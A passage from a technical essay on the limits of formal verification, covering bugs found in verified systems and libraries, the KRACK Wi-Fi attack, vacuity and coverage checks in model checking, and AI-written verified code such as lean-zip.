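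The small caches inside each core and the processor's branch-prediction tables can't be divided in this way, so the kernel has to clear them at every switch between domains. Because the time this takes can depend on what the last domain did, the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before it starts the next one. That time has to allow for the slowest possible switch, which requires a reliable bound on how long the kernel's code takes. The developers once had such a bound for older Arm processors, but Heiser reports that it went out of date after Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. His group has since redone the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

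Ge found that this worked in practice as far as the hardware allowed. The x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for clearing many of the structures inside the core, and some of those structures couldn't be switched off either, so some leaks were impossible to close. The kernel can try to overwrite a cache by loading known data into it, but proving that this works would require an exact model of how the cache chooses which data to discard, which manufacturers would be unlikely to provide.

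Sison's group therefore wants a new contract between hardware and software. Working with ETH Zürich, it now has Cheshire, a RISC-V platform with an instruction that clears all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. Cheshire's last-level cache also has partitions of adjustable size, which the kernel can clear one at a time.

The group is adding these requirements to seL4's existing proofs in Isabelle. The aim is to prove that seL4 enforces time protection if the hardware meets the contract. The present hardware assumption is known to be false. The new theorem would also rest on an assumption about hardware, but one that a chip designer can test by checking whether an instruction clears everything it should. The work was not finished in September 2026, when Sison described a new approach to the part of the proof that reaches down to the C code. This approach removed the main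 reason the new work kept breaking the existing correctness proofs.

Domains that never communicate are of limited use, so the group is also building one-way channels. A message from a low-security domain to a high-security one must not let the high-security domain signal back, for example by varying how long it takes to respond. Versions of these channels already run in seL4 on Cheshire, but the group still has to formalize the one-way property and prove that the channels have it.

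## Verified distributed systems and cryptographic libraries

The seL4 kernel's own developers reported the count of zero defects in its proved code, but outsiders have searched for bugs in some other verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved.

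A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must stay consistent when a message is lost or a machine crashes. Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, keep the same data on several servers and are designed to look like a single machine to their clients. They use MultiPaxos and Raft respectively, protocols that programmers often implement incorrectly. Chapar is a key-value store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency. For example, anyone who has read a reply should also be able to read the message it answers.

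### Sixteen bugs in three systems

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation, and wrote down guesses about what might be wrong. They tested them with a fuzzer, which randomly duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

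| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Interface code connects the proved part to the operating system, for example by sending messages and writing files. One bug in Verdi's interface code could destroy data. A Verdi server logs each operation to disk, and after every 1,000 operations it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log. The unproved code erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang, even though these systems are designed to keep running when machines fail.

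Chapar's interface bugs show how an assumption can fail. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that may lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties their model assumes. That is true, but their program didn't provide such a network.

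The IronFleet specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Clients resend a request when they suspect it was lost, so a server can receive it twice, and IronFleet's code discarded the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to stop it discarding duplicates, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank that used it could have credited one deposit twice. IronFleet's developers did not accept that the omission from the specification was a bug. They had known about it, their definition of consistency did not include exactly-once behaviour, and an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Whether or not it was a bug, anyone who relied on the proof for exactly-once behaviour would have been wrong. Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a tool that makes such changes automatically, an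 early use of mutants to test specifications.

The worst tool bug could make IronFleet's tools accept any program. The build program, NuBuild, ran the verifier on each file and read its output. The verifier relied on a separate prover. If the prover crashed, the verifier printed a line reporting zero errors and then a line reporting the crash, but NuBuild read only the first line. IronFleet's distribution also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. As a result, NuBuild approved and built programs that asserted "false". Neither the output-reading bug nor the library mismatch was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs, so inspecting the core checker would not have found either.

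### The protocols

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They then read a year of bug reports from four unverified systems that use similar protocols. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have more features and many more users.

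They attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary code, but a proved component can violate its specification only if the code has a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

One of Verdi's crashes did happen inside proved code. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that collected the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. Verdi's proof assumed unlimited memory, much as the textbook proofs of binary search assumed integers of unlimited size. The study counts this as an interface bug because the memory limit comes from the environment in which the code runs. A stricter reader could count it as a bug in the proved code, but not as a mistake in the protocol.

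### The libcrux dispute

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in the formal specifications or proofs. Both libraries came from Cryspen, a company that specializes in verification, and the messaging app Signal uses libcrux code. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits.

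One of the nine concerned how hpke-rs numbers its messages. The library encrypts each message with a key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and it makes the nonce from a message counter. As Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains, the counter had 32 bits, so its maximum was 4,294,967,295. The code checked for overflow against a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1, which a 32-bit counter never reaches. In a debug build, which programmers use for testing, Rust stops the program when a counter overflows. In a release build, which users run, the counter silently goes back to zero and the nonces repeat. With the widely used cipher AES-GCM, an attacker can then recover the key that protects messages from forgery.

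A session would need about 4.3 billion messages to get there, which would take about 50 days at a thousand messages a second. This may be why the two companies disagreed about its severity, with Cryspen rating it medium and Symbolic Software rating it critical.

An error in the specification concerned ML-KEM, a US standard with which two computers can agree on a secret key even if an attacker has a quantum computer. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space it compresses each one to a number y of d bits, and later it expands y again with this formula:

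Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so adding half of the divisor first rounds to the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that Cryspen's specification always added 1664 instead. That is about half of 3329, the divisor in compression, so it is correct there, and someone had probably copied it from there. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software writes that the two disagree on every input. This is true for the smaller values of d that ML-KEM uses, but at d = 11 they agree on about two-thirds of inputs.

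The running code used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. The proof never ran because Cryspen's build scripts accepted the proofs of certain modules without checking them. These included the module that linked the code to this formula, although the project's status table listed it as fully verified.

A false lemma survived in a similar way. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, all fit in a single bit. The scripts skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled them. The lemma counts as an unproved component because the proof checker never ran on it.

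### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) on 12 February, before Symbolic Software had published the specification errors. He wrote that verified software can have bugs, and that in a decade of projects these had repeatedly turned up in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform code. He described libcrux as a young pre-release library whose repository documented which modules had proofs, and said anyone planning to use it should talk to the developers first.

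Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs. One was in code for ARM processors that lack a particular instruction, and it corrupted a hash function and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025). The other was in an unverified wrapper. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan wrote, and asked to be told of any.

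Symbolic Software answered by citing the decompression formula, the false lemma and another error in the ML-KEM specification, which omitted a step in encryption. Whether these errors refute Bhargavan's claim depends on what "verified code" means. The claim holds for the code, since the program that users ran was correct in all three cases, but not for the proofs. A user who took the status table to mean that a machine had checked ML-KEM against the standard was wrong, because part of the specification differed from the standard and some of the checks had never been run.

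The companies also gave conflicting accounts of the process. Bhargavan wrote that all the code had to pass verification before the developers merged any change. According to Symbolic Software's reading of the build scripts, verification skipped some modules. The scripts are public, so an assessor could settle the matter by reading them, which is much easier than following the proofs.

The dispute was also about how Cryspen treated Symbolic Software. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) says Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's four proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its disclosures irresponsible and then used the fixes without credit. But Cryspen's security advisory of 12 February, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the fixed problems. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work with the company and be patient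 while it investigated.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. Both had the same types of failure, but the developers differed significantly in how well they managed them. Kobeissi judged this by their documentation, whether proofs ran in the automated builds, and how clearly they described what was verified.

### Gaps in the translation from Rust

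Cryspen's developers write new code in Rust, but the proofs are in F*, a language and proof tool that can't process Rust code. A program called hax translates the Rust into F* in 35 steps, none of which anyone has verified. A proof in F* therefore applies to the Rust program only if the translation has the same meaning. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five small programs to demonstrate places where the meaning changes or where the translation gives F* too little information to prove anything useful.

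One of the five uses the cipher ChaCha20, which scrambles data by rotating the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. hax's library specified to F* only that rotation takes two numbers and returns a number, not which number it returns. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) explains that F* would therefore also accept a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places. An ordinary test against ChaCha20's published test values should immediately expose this mistake, which the proof misses.

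Tests help less with another example, from the signature scheme Ed25519. The program should clear one bit of a secret number but sets it instead. The next line uses the hax command `assume!`, which does nothing in Rust but adds a fact to the F* proof, in this case that the bit is clear. This contradicts the previous line, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so F* approves the rest of the function. The signatures still verify, so a test that signs a message and checks the signature also passes.

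F* fully accepted three of the five programs. The other two contained a type of loop that hax translated badly, but F* failed on them only because of an unrelated limit in F* itself. Projects that use hax usually exempt modules with such loops from full checking.

Kobeissi wrote all five as demonstrations, so they don't show that any shipped library contains such a fault. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax correctly verifies simpler code, such as arithmetic with stated bounds and loops that run a known number of times. It told the maintainers about the loop problem before publication and described the fix as one line. It called two of the gaps fundamental and suggested Aeneas, a tool that starts from a later stage of Rust compilation, as a way to close them. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announces a route from Rust to the proof assistant Lean that uses Aeneas and skips the 35 steps. According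 to Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026), the older route to F* was still one of hax's two main routes in July 2026.

### What the two counts can support

Unproved code accounts for 11 of Fonseca's 16 bugs and 9 of Kobeissi's 13. Both shares are 69%, but this is a coincidence, because each depends on how much unproved code there was and how long the searchers spent on it. Neither study measures the number of opportunities for a bug. The counts also don't give a rate of bugs per verified system, because Fonseca and colleagues chose three prototypes and Kobeissi chose one company's products.

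The totals also depend on what counts as one bug and where the search stops. By March 2026 Symbolic Software had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects, while Kobeissi's thirteen come from two libraries. Symbolic Software's count includes a mistake that cut the number of possible Ed25519 keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to guess. That mistake and the repeated nonce each count as one vulnerability.

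The counts are good evidence that serious bugs reach users of verified software, and they show where some of those bugs were. Fonseca's study also allows a comparison, because the same people searched inside and outside the proved code. All 16 bugs were in the specification, interface code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines. A deliberate search of the much larger protocol code found none. Kobeissi's study is weaker evidence about proved code in general, because some of the proofs it examined had never been run.

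The verified library HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code. According to *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025), it or its sister libraries run in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python. Bhargavan, who helped build HACL*, reports that in nine years its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and that users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the code. As with seL4, this record comes from the developers themselves.

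In the one test of libcrux with a known number of trials, reported in *Roughly one in twelve*, bshastry ran five independent implementations of ML-KEM on the same inputs, about 181 million calls in all, and libcrux never disagreed with the others. The test covered the C code that Signal uses, which a chain of tools generates from the Rust and which the F* proofs don't cover. It could not have found a mistake that all five libraries share, nor could it have found the specification errors, because the specification isn't executed.

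### A proof of the Wi-Fi handshake

Mathy Vanhoef discovered KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that succeeded although the proofs about Wi-Fi were sound. WPA2, the security standard for most Wi-Fi networks at the time, is based on a standard named IEEE 802.11i. It begins each connection with an exchange of four messages called the 4-way handshake, in which the client, such as a phone, and the access point prove to each other that they know the network's password and agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake correct and stated that the proof held for a variety of ways of recovering from failures.

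At a PhD defence in July 2016, somebody asked Vanhoef whether WPA2 was really secure. Vanhoef (2017), in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, recalls the answer, which was that it seemed so, since there had been no attacks in 14 years and it was "proven secure". The attack appeared the following year. It makes the client install the same key twice:

1. The access point sends message 3. The client replies with message 4 and installs the key, which means that it starts to encrypt with it and sets its nonce counter to zero.
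2. The attacker, who relays the radio traffic between the two, blocks message 4.
3. The access point gets no reply and sends message 3 again, as the standard allows.
4. The client sends message 4 again, this time encrypted because the key is already in use. It then reinstalls the key and sets the counter back to zero.
5. The client's next message has the same nonce as the encrypted message 4.

The cipher combines each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce, so the same stream now encrypts two messages. The attacker knows most of message 4 from the unencrypted copy, so they can work out the matching part of the stream and use it to decrypt the next message.

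*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists what researchers had proved: the key that the two sides negotiate stays secret, and the encryption protocol is secure. Both remained true during the attack, because the attacker never learns the key. The handshake proof modeled how the two sides come to share a key but not when the client installs it, so the model couldn't distinguish one installation from two. The encryption proof assumed that no nonce repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake kept this assumption true.

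A proof of the whole Wi-Fi connection would have had to link the handshake proof to the encryption proof by showing that a client never installs the same key twice. The fix was to make devices follow that rule. The same attack works on Wi-Fi's group key handshake, which the 2005 proof also covered.

Bertie, Cryspen's implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, had a similar problem. The Project Everest Team mentions a proof that Bertie's cryptography is secure. In 2026, Symbolic Software found that Bertie's client accepted a certificate from anyone. An attacker could make a certificate for any website, and the client would set up a properly encrypted connection to the attacker. Bhargavan had noted that Cryspen's libraries differ in how ready they are for real use, and Bertie's own description is "minimal". But a reader who knew only about the proof would have had no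 reason to suspect that the client didn't check who it was connecting to.

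## Vacuous passes and specification coverage in model checking

In Kobeissi's Ed25519 example, a contradictory assumption let F* accept a function that did the wrong thing. Model checkers have a similar weakness. When a property fails, a model checker prints a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks the property, but most model checkers give no such detail when a property holds. The design may be right, or the result may be a vacuous pass, in which the situation the property describes never arises in the model.

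Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), who checked hardware designs at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. Those passes were no evidence that the design worked, and they always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from one company's projects.

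### A request that never comes

Suppose an engineer wants a device to acknowledge every request eventually. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, the property is:

G(req → F ack)

G means "at every step", and F means "at this step or a later one". So whenever there is a request, an acknowledgement follows sooner or later.

Suppose the environment model keeps the reset signal on by mistake, and the device receives no requests during a reset. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the property holds at every step, even if the design has no acknowledgement circuit.

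A design fault can have the same effect, for example if a control circuit gets stuck before it reaches the state where it accepts requests. A slip in the specification, such as naming an unused signal instead of `req`, can also cause it. Contradictory assumptions in the environment model are worse, because the model then has no runs and every property about all runs passes.

### The replacement test

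Beer and colleagues defined a vacuous pass in terms of subformulas, which are parts of a formula that are themselves formulas, such as `F ack`. A subformula ψ does not affect a property φ in a model M if any formula can replace ψ without changing whether φ holds in M. The property passes vacuously if it holds in M and some subformula does not affect it.

Nobody can try every possible ξ. Kupferman and Vardi showed in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that one replacement is enough for each occurrence of a subformula. The replacement is the one that makes the whole property as strict as possible. If the strictest version holds, all the others hold too. For the request property, the tests are:

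- Replace `F ack` with "false". The property becomes G(req → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If this holds, the original property passed vacuously.
- Replace `req` with "true". The property becomes G(F ack), which means that acknowledgements keep coming whether or not anyone asks. If this holds, requests make no difference to the result.

If a stricter version fails, the model checker prints a counterexample to it. For the version with "false", the counterexample is a run in which a request occurs. Because the original property holds on every run, an acknowledgement must follow that request. Such a run is called an interesting witness, and an engineer can read it to see how the device handles a request.

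Beer and colleagues' method worked only for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to richer logics and examined each formula more closely, which in the simplest version requires an extra model-checking run for each subformula. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, then showed how to thoroughly check properties in CTL, a widely used temporal logic, with very little extra work. Their check occasionally took less time than ordinary model checking.

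### Vacuous passes that users ignore

More thorough checks also produce more reports that engineers don't care about. Shoham Ben-David, one of the IBM researchers who had found that vacuous passes always meant a real problem, later wrote *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* with Orna Kupferman. They acknowledge that users value some vacuity results highly and regard others as meaningless. Engineers who get too many meaningless results may stop reading the reports.

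They propose ranking the results by how likely the stricter property would be to hold by chance if each signal were a fair coin toss at every step. The chance of no request in ten steps is 1 in 1,024, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer, so if "no request ever occurs" holds in the model, something must be preventing requests. But a random signal comes on infinitely often with probability 1, so it is unremarkable if "acknowledgements keep coming" holds.

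The ranking fits the request example well, but a high rank can also result from a good design. Suppose a design that prevents all memory errors is checked against the property "every memory error eventually raises an alarm". The stricter version, "no memory error ever occurs", has probability zero in a random run, so the method would rank this vacuous pass as worrying. The engineer would learn that the design prevents errors, and also that nobody has checked the alarm. Checking it would require a model in which errors can happen.

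### An arbiter and four mutants

A property can pass non-vacuously and still constrain little of the design's behaviour. Specification coverage measures how much of that behaviour the specification constrains. Vacuity checks change the property, whereas coverage checks change the model to produce variants called mutants. If a mutant still satisfies the specification, the specification doesn't constrain whatever the change affected.

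An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource, such as a memory bus. Suppose that two clients each have a request line and a grant line:

- If one client asks, it gets a grant in the same clock cycle.
- If both ask, the arbiter serves the client that it did not serve last. It keeps track of this in a variable called `last`.
- The environment model assumes that a client keeps asking until it gets a grant.

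An engineer proves that the arbiter never grants both clients at once. The table shows the results of checking four mutants against this property and two others.

| Mutant | Never two grants | Every request is eventually granted | No grant without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants both clients when both ask | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Never serves client 2 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Grants client 1 when nobody asks | Missed | Missed | Caught |
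| Waits one cycle before serving a client | Missed | Missed | Missed |

"Never two grants" catches one of the four mutants, and all three properties together catch three. An arbiter that never grants anything would satisfy both "never two grants" and "no grant without a request".

The slow arbiter survives because "eventually" sets no deadline. A fourth property, "a client that is the only one requesting gets its grant in the same cycle", would catch it. This property is needed only if the clients cannot wait a cycle. If they can wait, the specification can leave the timing open, and the mutant is harmless.

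A vacuity check would also have helped with the mutant that never serves client 2. "Never two grants" passes vacuously on that mutant because the stricter property "client 2 never gets a grant" also holds. In the correct arbiter, the stricter property fails, and the counterexample shows client 2 receiving a grant.

The share of mutants caught depends on which mutants someone chose. Adding ten more mutants that grant both clients at once would raise the score of "never two grants" from 1 in 4 to 11 in 14 without improving the property.

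### Counting covered states

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage Estimation for Symbolic Model Checking*, chose the changes systematically. Each change flips the value of one output signal in a single state of the model. If the property now fails, that state is covered. The signal's coverage is the number of covered states divided by the number of reachable states.

The arbiter has eight reachable states, one for each combination of the two request lines and `last`. For client 2's grant line, the three properties cover the following states:

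- "Never two grants" covers the 3 states in which client 1 has the grant, because switching on client 2's grant there makes two.
- "No grant without a request" covers the 4 states in which client 2 isn't asking. Two of these are already covered, so the total rises to 5.
- "Every request is eventually granted" covers the 3 states in which client 2 gets its grant. If the grant disappears, client 2 might never ask again, so no later grant makes up for it.

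Coverage therefore goes from 3/8 to 5/8 to 8/8. But the slow arbiter satisfies all three properties, so even 100% coverage does not mean that the specification determines the arbiter's behaviour. Flipping a value removes a grant, while the slow arbiter only delays it, which no single flip can do.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Hoskote and colleagues used their measure in real model-checking projects and found several coverage gaps, one of which led them to a bug that the original model checking had missed.

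Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi refined the measure in *Coverage metrics for temporal logic model checking* by separating the system from its environment. The clients control the arbiter's request lines, so flipping one in the model does not imitate a fault in the arbiter. They also distinguished flipping a value in one state from changing part of the circuit's logic everywhere. Fixing `last` at one value, for example, affects every state in which both clients ask. Checking each variant separately is slow, so one of their algorithms saves work by exploiting what the variants have in common.

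*Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Geist and Grumberg, 1999) compares the implementation with the most permissive model that satisfies the specification. Any behaviour found only in the permissive model is one that the specification allows but the designers did not build. For "never two grants" and "no grant without a request", the permissive model includes both the slow arbiter and the one that never grants anything, so nobody has to devise them as mutants. But a specification that leaves no such difference describes the implementation almost completely, and is as hard to review as the design itself.

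### Coverage from the proof

A model checker can also get coverage information from the proof itself. Many model checkers build a logical formula that can be true only if the property fails, then use a program called a SAT solver to show that it can't be true. The solver can report which parts of the formula it used in the proof. Ghassabani, Whalen and colleagues (2017) developed coverage measures from this information in *Proof-Based Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*.

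The proof of "never two grants" is short. Suppose both clients have a grant. Each must have asked, so each must have won a contest. Client 1 wins only if `last` is 2, and client 2 wins only if `last` is 1. The variable can't have both values, so the clients can't both have a grant.

This argument uses the rules for giving grants but not the rule for updating `last`, so "never two grants" would hold even if the update rule were wrong. For example, if `last` always stayed at 2, client 1 would win every contest, and client 2 would wait for as long as client 1 kept asking. The proof that every request is eventually granted does depend on the update rule.

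It also needs the assumption that clients keep asking. If client 2 loses a contest and gives up, its request is never granted. The proofs of the other two properties don't use this assumption. An assessor with a list of the assumptions used for each property knows which facts about the world to check, and can ignore assumptions that no proof needs.

Proof-based coverage takes less computation than checking hundreds of mutants, but it can overstate how much of the design a property checks. The proof of "never two grants" uses the rule for client 2's grants, so this rule counts as covered. But the mutant that never serves client 2 changes that rule and still passes. A property can also have several proofs that use different parts of the design, so whether a part counts as covered may depend on the proof.

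### Mutants in program verification

Fonseca and colleagues used mutants to test IronFleet's specification, and several tools now automate such experiments for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes preconditions (what must be true when a function starts) and postconditions (what must be true when it ends), and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.

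*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to code, imitating common programming mistakes, and runs the verifier on each altered program. Some of its 32 kinds of change are based on real bug fixes in Dafny projects. Its developers ran it on 794 programs and examined by hand some of the altered programs that still passed verification. They found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code examined.

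Surviving mutants need inspection by hand because they don't always indicate a weak specification. For example, a function that finds the largest number in a list may replace its current maximum when it finds a larger number, or when it finds one at least as large. It returns the same number either way, so no reasonable specification could distinguish the two versions. Existing tests can help sort the survivors, because a mutant that satisfies the specification but fails a test shows that somebody wanted behaviour the specification leaves out.

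The count of rejected mutants can also make a specification look stronger than it is. A model checker that searches every state rejects a mutant only if the mutant breaks the property. But a Dafny proof usually depends on hints that the programmer wrote for the original code, such as loop invariants. A mutation can make a hint false even though the program still meets its specification, and the verifier then rejects the mutant.

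*IronSpec* (2024), by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tests specifications using automatic sanity checks, mutations of the specification, and a method for writing "spec-testing proofs". In a spec-testing proof, the programmer takes a concrete case and proves that the specification gives the expected verdict. For a sorting routine with input 3, 1, 2, the programmer would try to prove that the specification accepts 1, 2, 3 and rejects the empty list. If the specification requires only ascending order, the second proof fails, which exposes the weakness.

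Mutating the specification works much like a vacuity check. If the code also satisfies a stricter version, the original may have been too loose, or it may have been loose on purpose. For instance, some sorting programs keep equal items in their original order, but a specification may not require this because many users don't need it.

Goldweber and colleagues tried the methods on 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten bugs, including at least one in each of the six systems. Six systems are too few to give a general rate, but their developers had already finished proofs against these specifications without exposing the bugs.

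None of these methods is limited to specifications that people wrote, and weak or vacuous specifications are also a problem in AI-written software.

### Checking Arm's confidential computing firmware

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture shows how a vacuous pass could arise in an industrial project. This feature of Arm's processors lets a customer run a virtual machine on somebody else's computer, in a protected area called a Realm. The computer's operating system still decides how much memory each Realm gets but can't read that memory. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor enforces these rules. Arm checked the monitor's specification and a prototype of its code using methods that included theorem proving and model checking.

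*Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) describes a further check of the monitor with another model checker, ESBMC, because a single tool may miss bugs. The checks come from small test programs, called harnesses, that engineers generate from the specification. One of them concerns a command that copies data into a Realm. The command should return an error if the source address is not at the start of a memory block. The harness works as follows:

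1. It sets up an arbitrary state of the firmware and arbitrary inputs to the command, including the source address.
2. It records whether the address is misaligned.
3. It runs the command.
4. It asserts that, if the address was misaligned, the command returned the right error.

The values are arbitrary, so the model checker checks all of them. But the assertion has the same form as the request property, so it would pass vacuously if a mistake in the setup allowed only aligned addresses. An engineer can guard against this by having the model checker search for a run in which the address is misaligned.

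Loops can also cause vacuous passes. In bounded verification, ESBMC unwinds each loop only up to a limit. If the limit is too low and the tool drops the runs that need more repetitions, it may drop every run that would have reached a later assertion, and that assertion then passes. Bounded model checkers can usually check that the limit was high enough, but this takes extra time.

ESBMC found specification failures in the monitor in a reasonable time. A second tool protects against mistakes in the first, but not against omissions in the specification. Tools that run the same harnesses check the same conditions, so if the specification has no condition for some dangerous input, neither tool will check it.

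### Hazards with no variable in the model

All these methods look for behaviour that the specification fails to constrain within the model. They could not have caught the cache-maintenance crash in seL4, because the kernel met the specification with or without the missing check. A mutation tool could have added or removed the check, but the surviving mutant would have looked harmless.

The same thing can happen to the arbiter. Suppose the two clients share a memory bus, and each client needs one cycle after its grant ends to stop driving the wires. If client 2 gets a grant in the cycle after client 1's, both drive the bus at once and corrupt the data. The model has variables for requests, grants and `last`, but none for which client is driving the wires. The arbiter still satisfies all four properties, every state is covered, and the properties catch all four mutants.

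Once somebody adds a variable for each client's connection to the bus and the property "the clients never drive the bus together", the model checker finds the fault immediately. It prints a run in which both clients request the bus, client 1 goes first, and client 2 follows one cycle later. But someone has to recognize that the variable is needed, either from knowing how the bus works or through a deliberate search for hazards like those assessors carry out.

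## Verified software written by AI

Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than one gigabyte, the output is the original data.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip also has proofs about parts of the compression format. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker would send a file made some other way.

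In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to attack lean-zip and described the result on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover.

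The first bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. No theorems covered this code. A ZIP file's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The `unzip` program makes this check and handles such files safely.

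The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as allocating memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, a 64-bit sum that can overflow. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a whole file into them, overwriting the memory after them. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, and the runtime is part of the trusted base of every Lean program.

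The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it looks. In its report, Claude attributed the result to Lean's type system, which also protects Lean code without proofs. The archive reader, for example, had no theorems and no memory errors of its own. The tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors, so they could easily have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data. The theorem rules out that error, at least for data that lean-zip compressed.

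### Sound and complete specifications

People can read lean-zip's main theorem in a minute. When models write specifications for thousands of functions, somebody needs an automatic way to judge them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses two properties:

- A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour.
- It is complete if it rejects wrong behaviour.

The word "sound" means something else for a proof checker, which is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

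A tester can check a specification's soundness and completeness before anyone writes the program. The tester collects inputs with their correct outputs, and the specification passes the soundness test if it accepts every pair. The tester then alters the outputs. Completeness is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists, and no item to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it behaves like this:

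| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification is sound on this test but rejects only two of the four wrong outputs. The correction changes one symbol to require that an item be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists.

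The scores depend on the tests, just as a mutation score depends on the choice of mutants. A specification can pass a few examples and still reject a correct output that nobody tried. Tests also cannot determine what the user wanted. "Remove duplicates" could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4, and only the user knows which is right.

### Fifteen thousand accepted specifications

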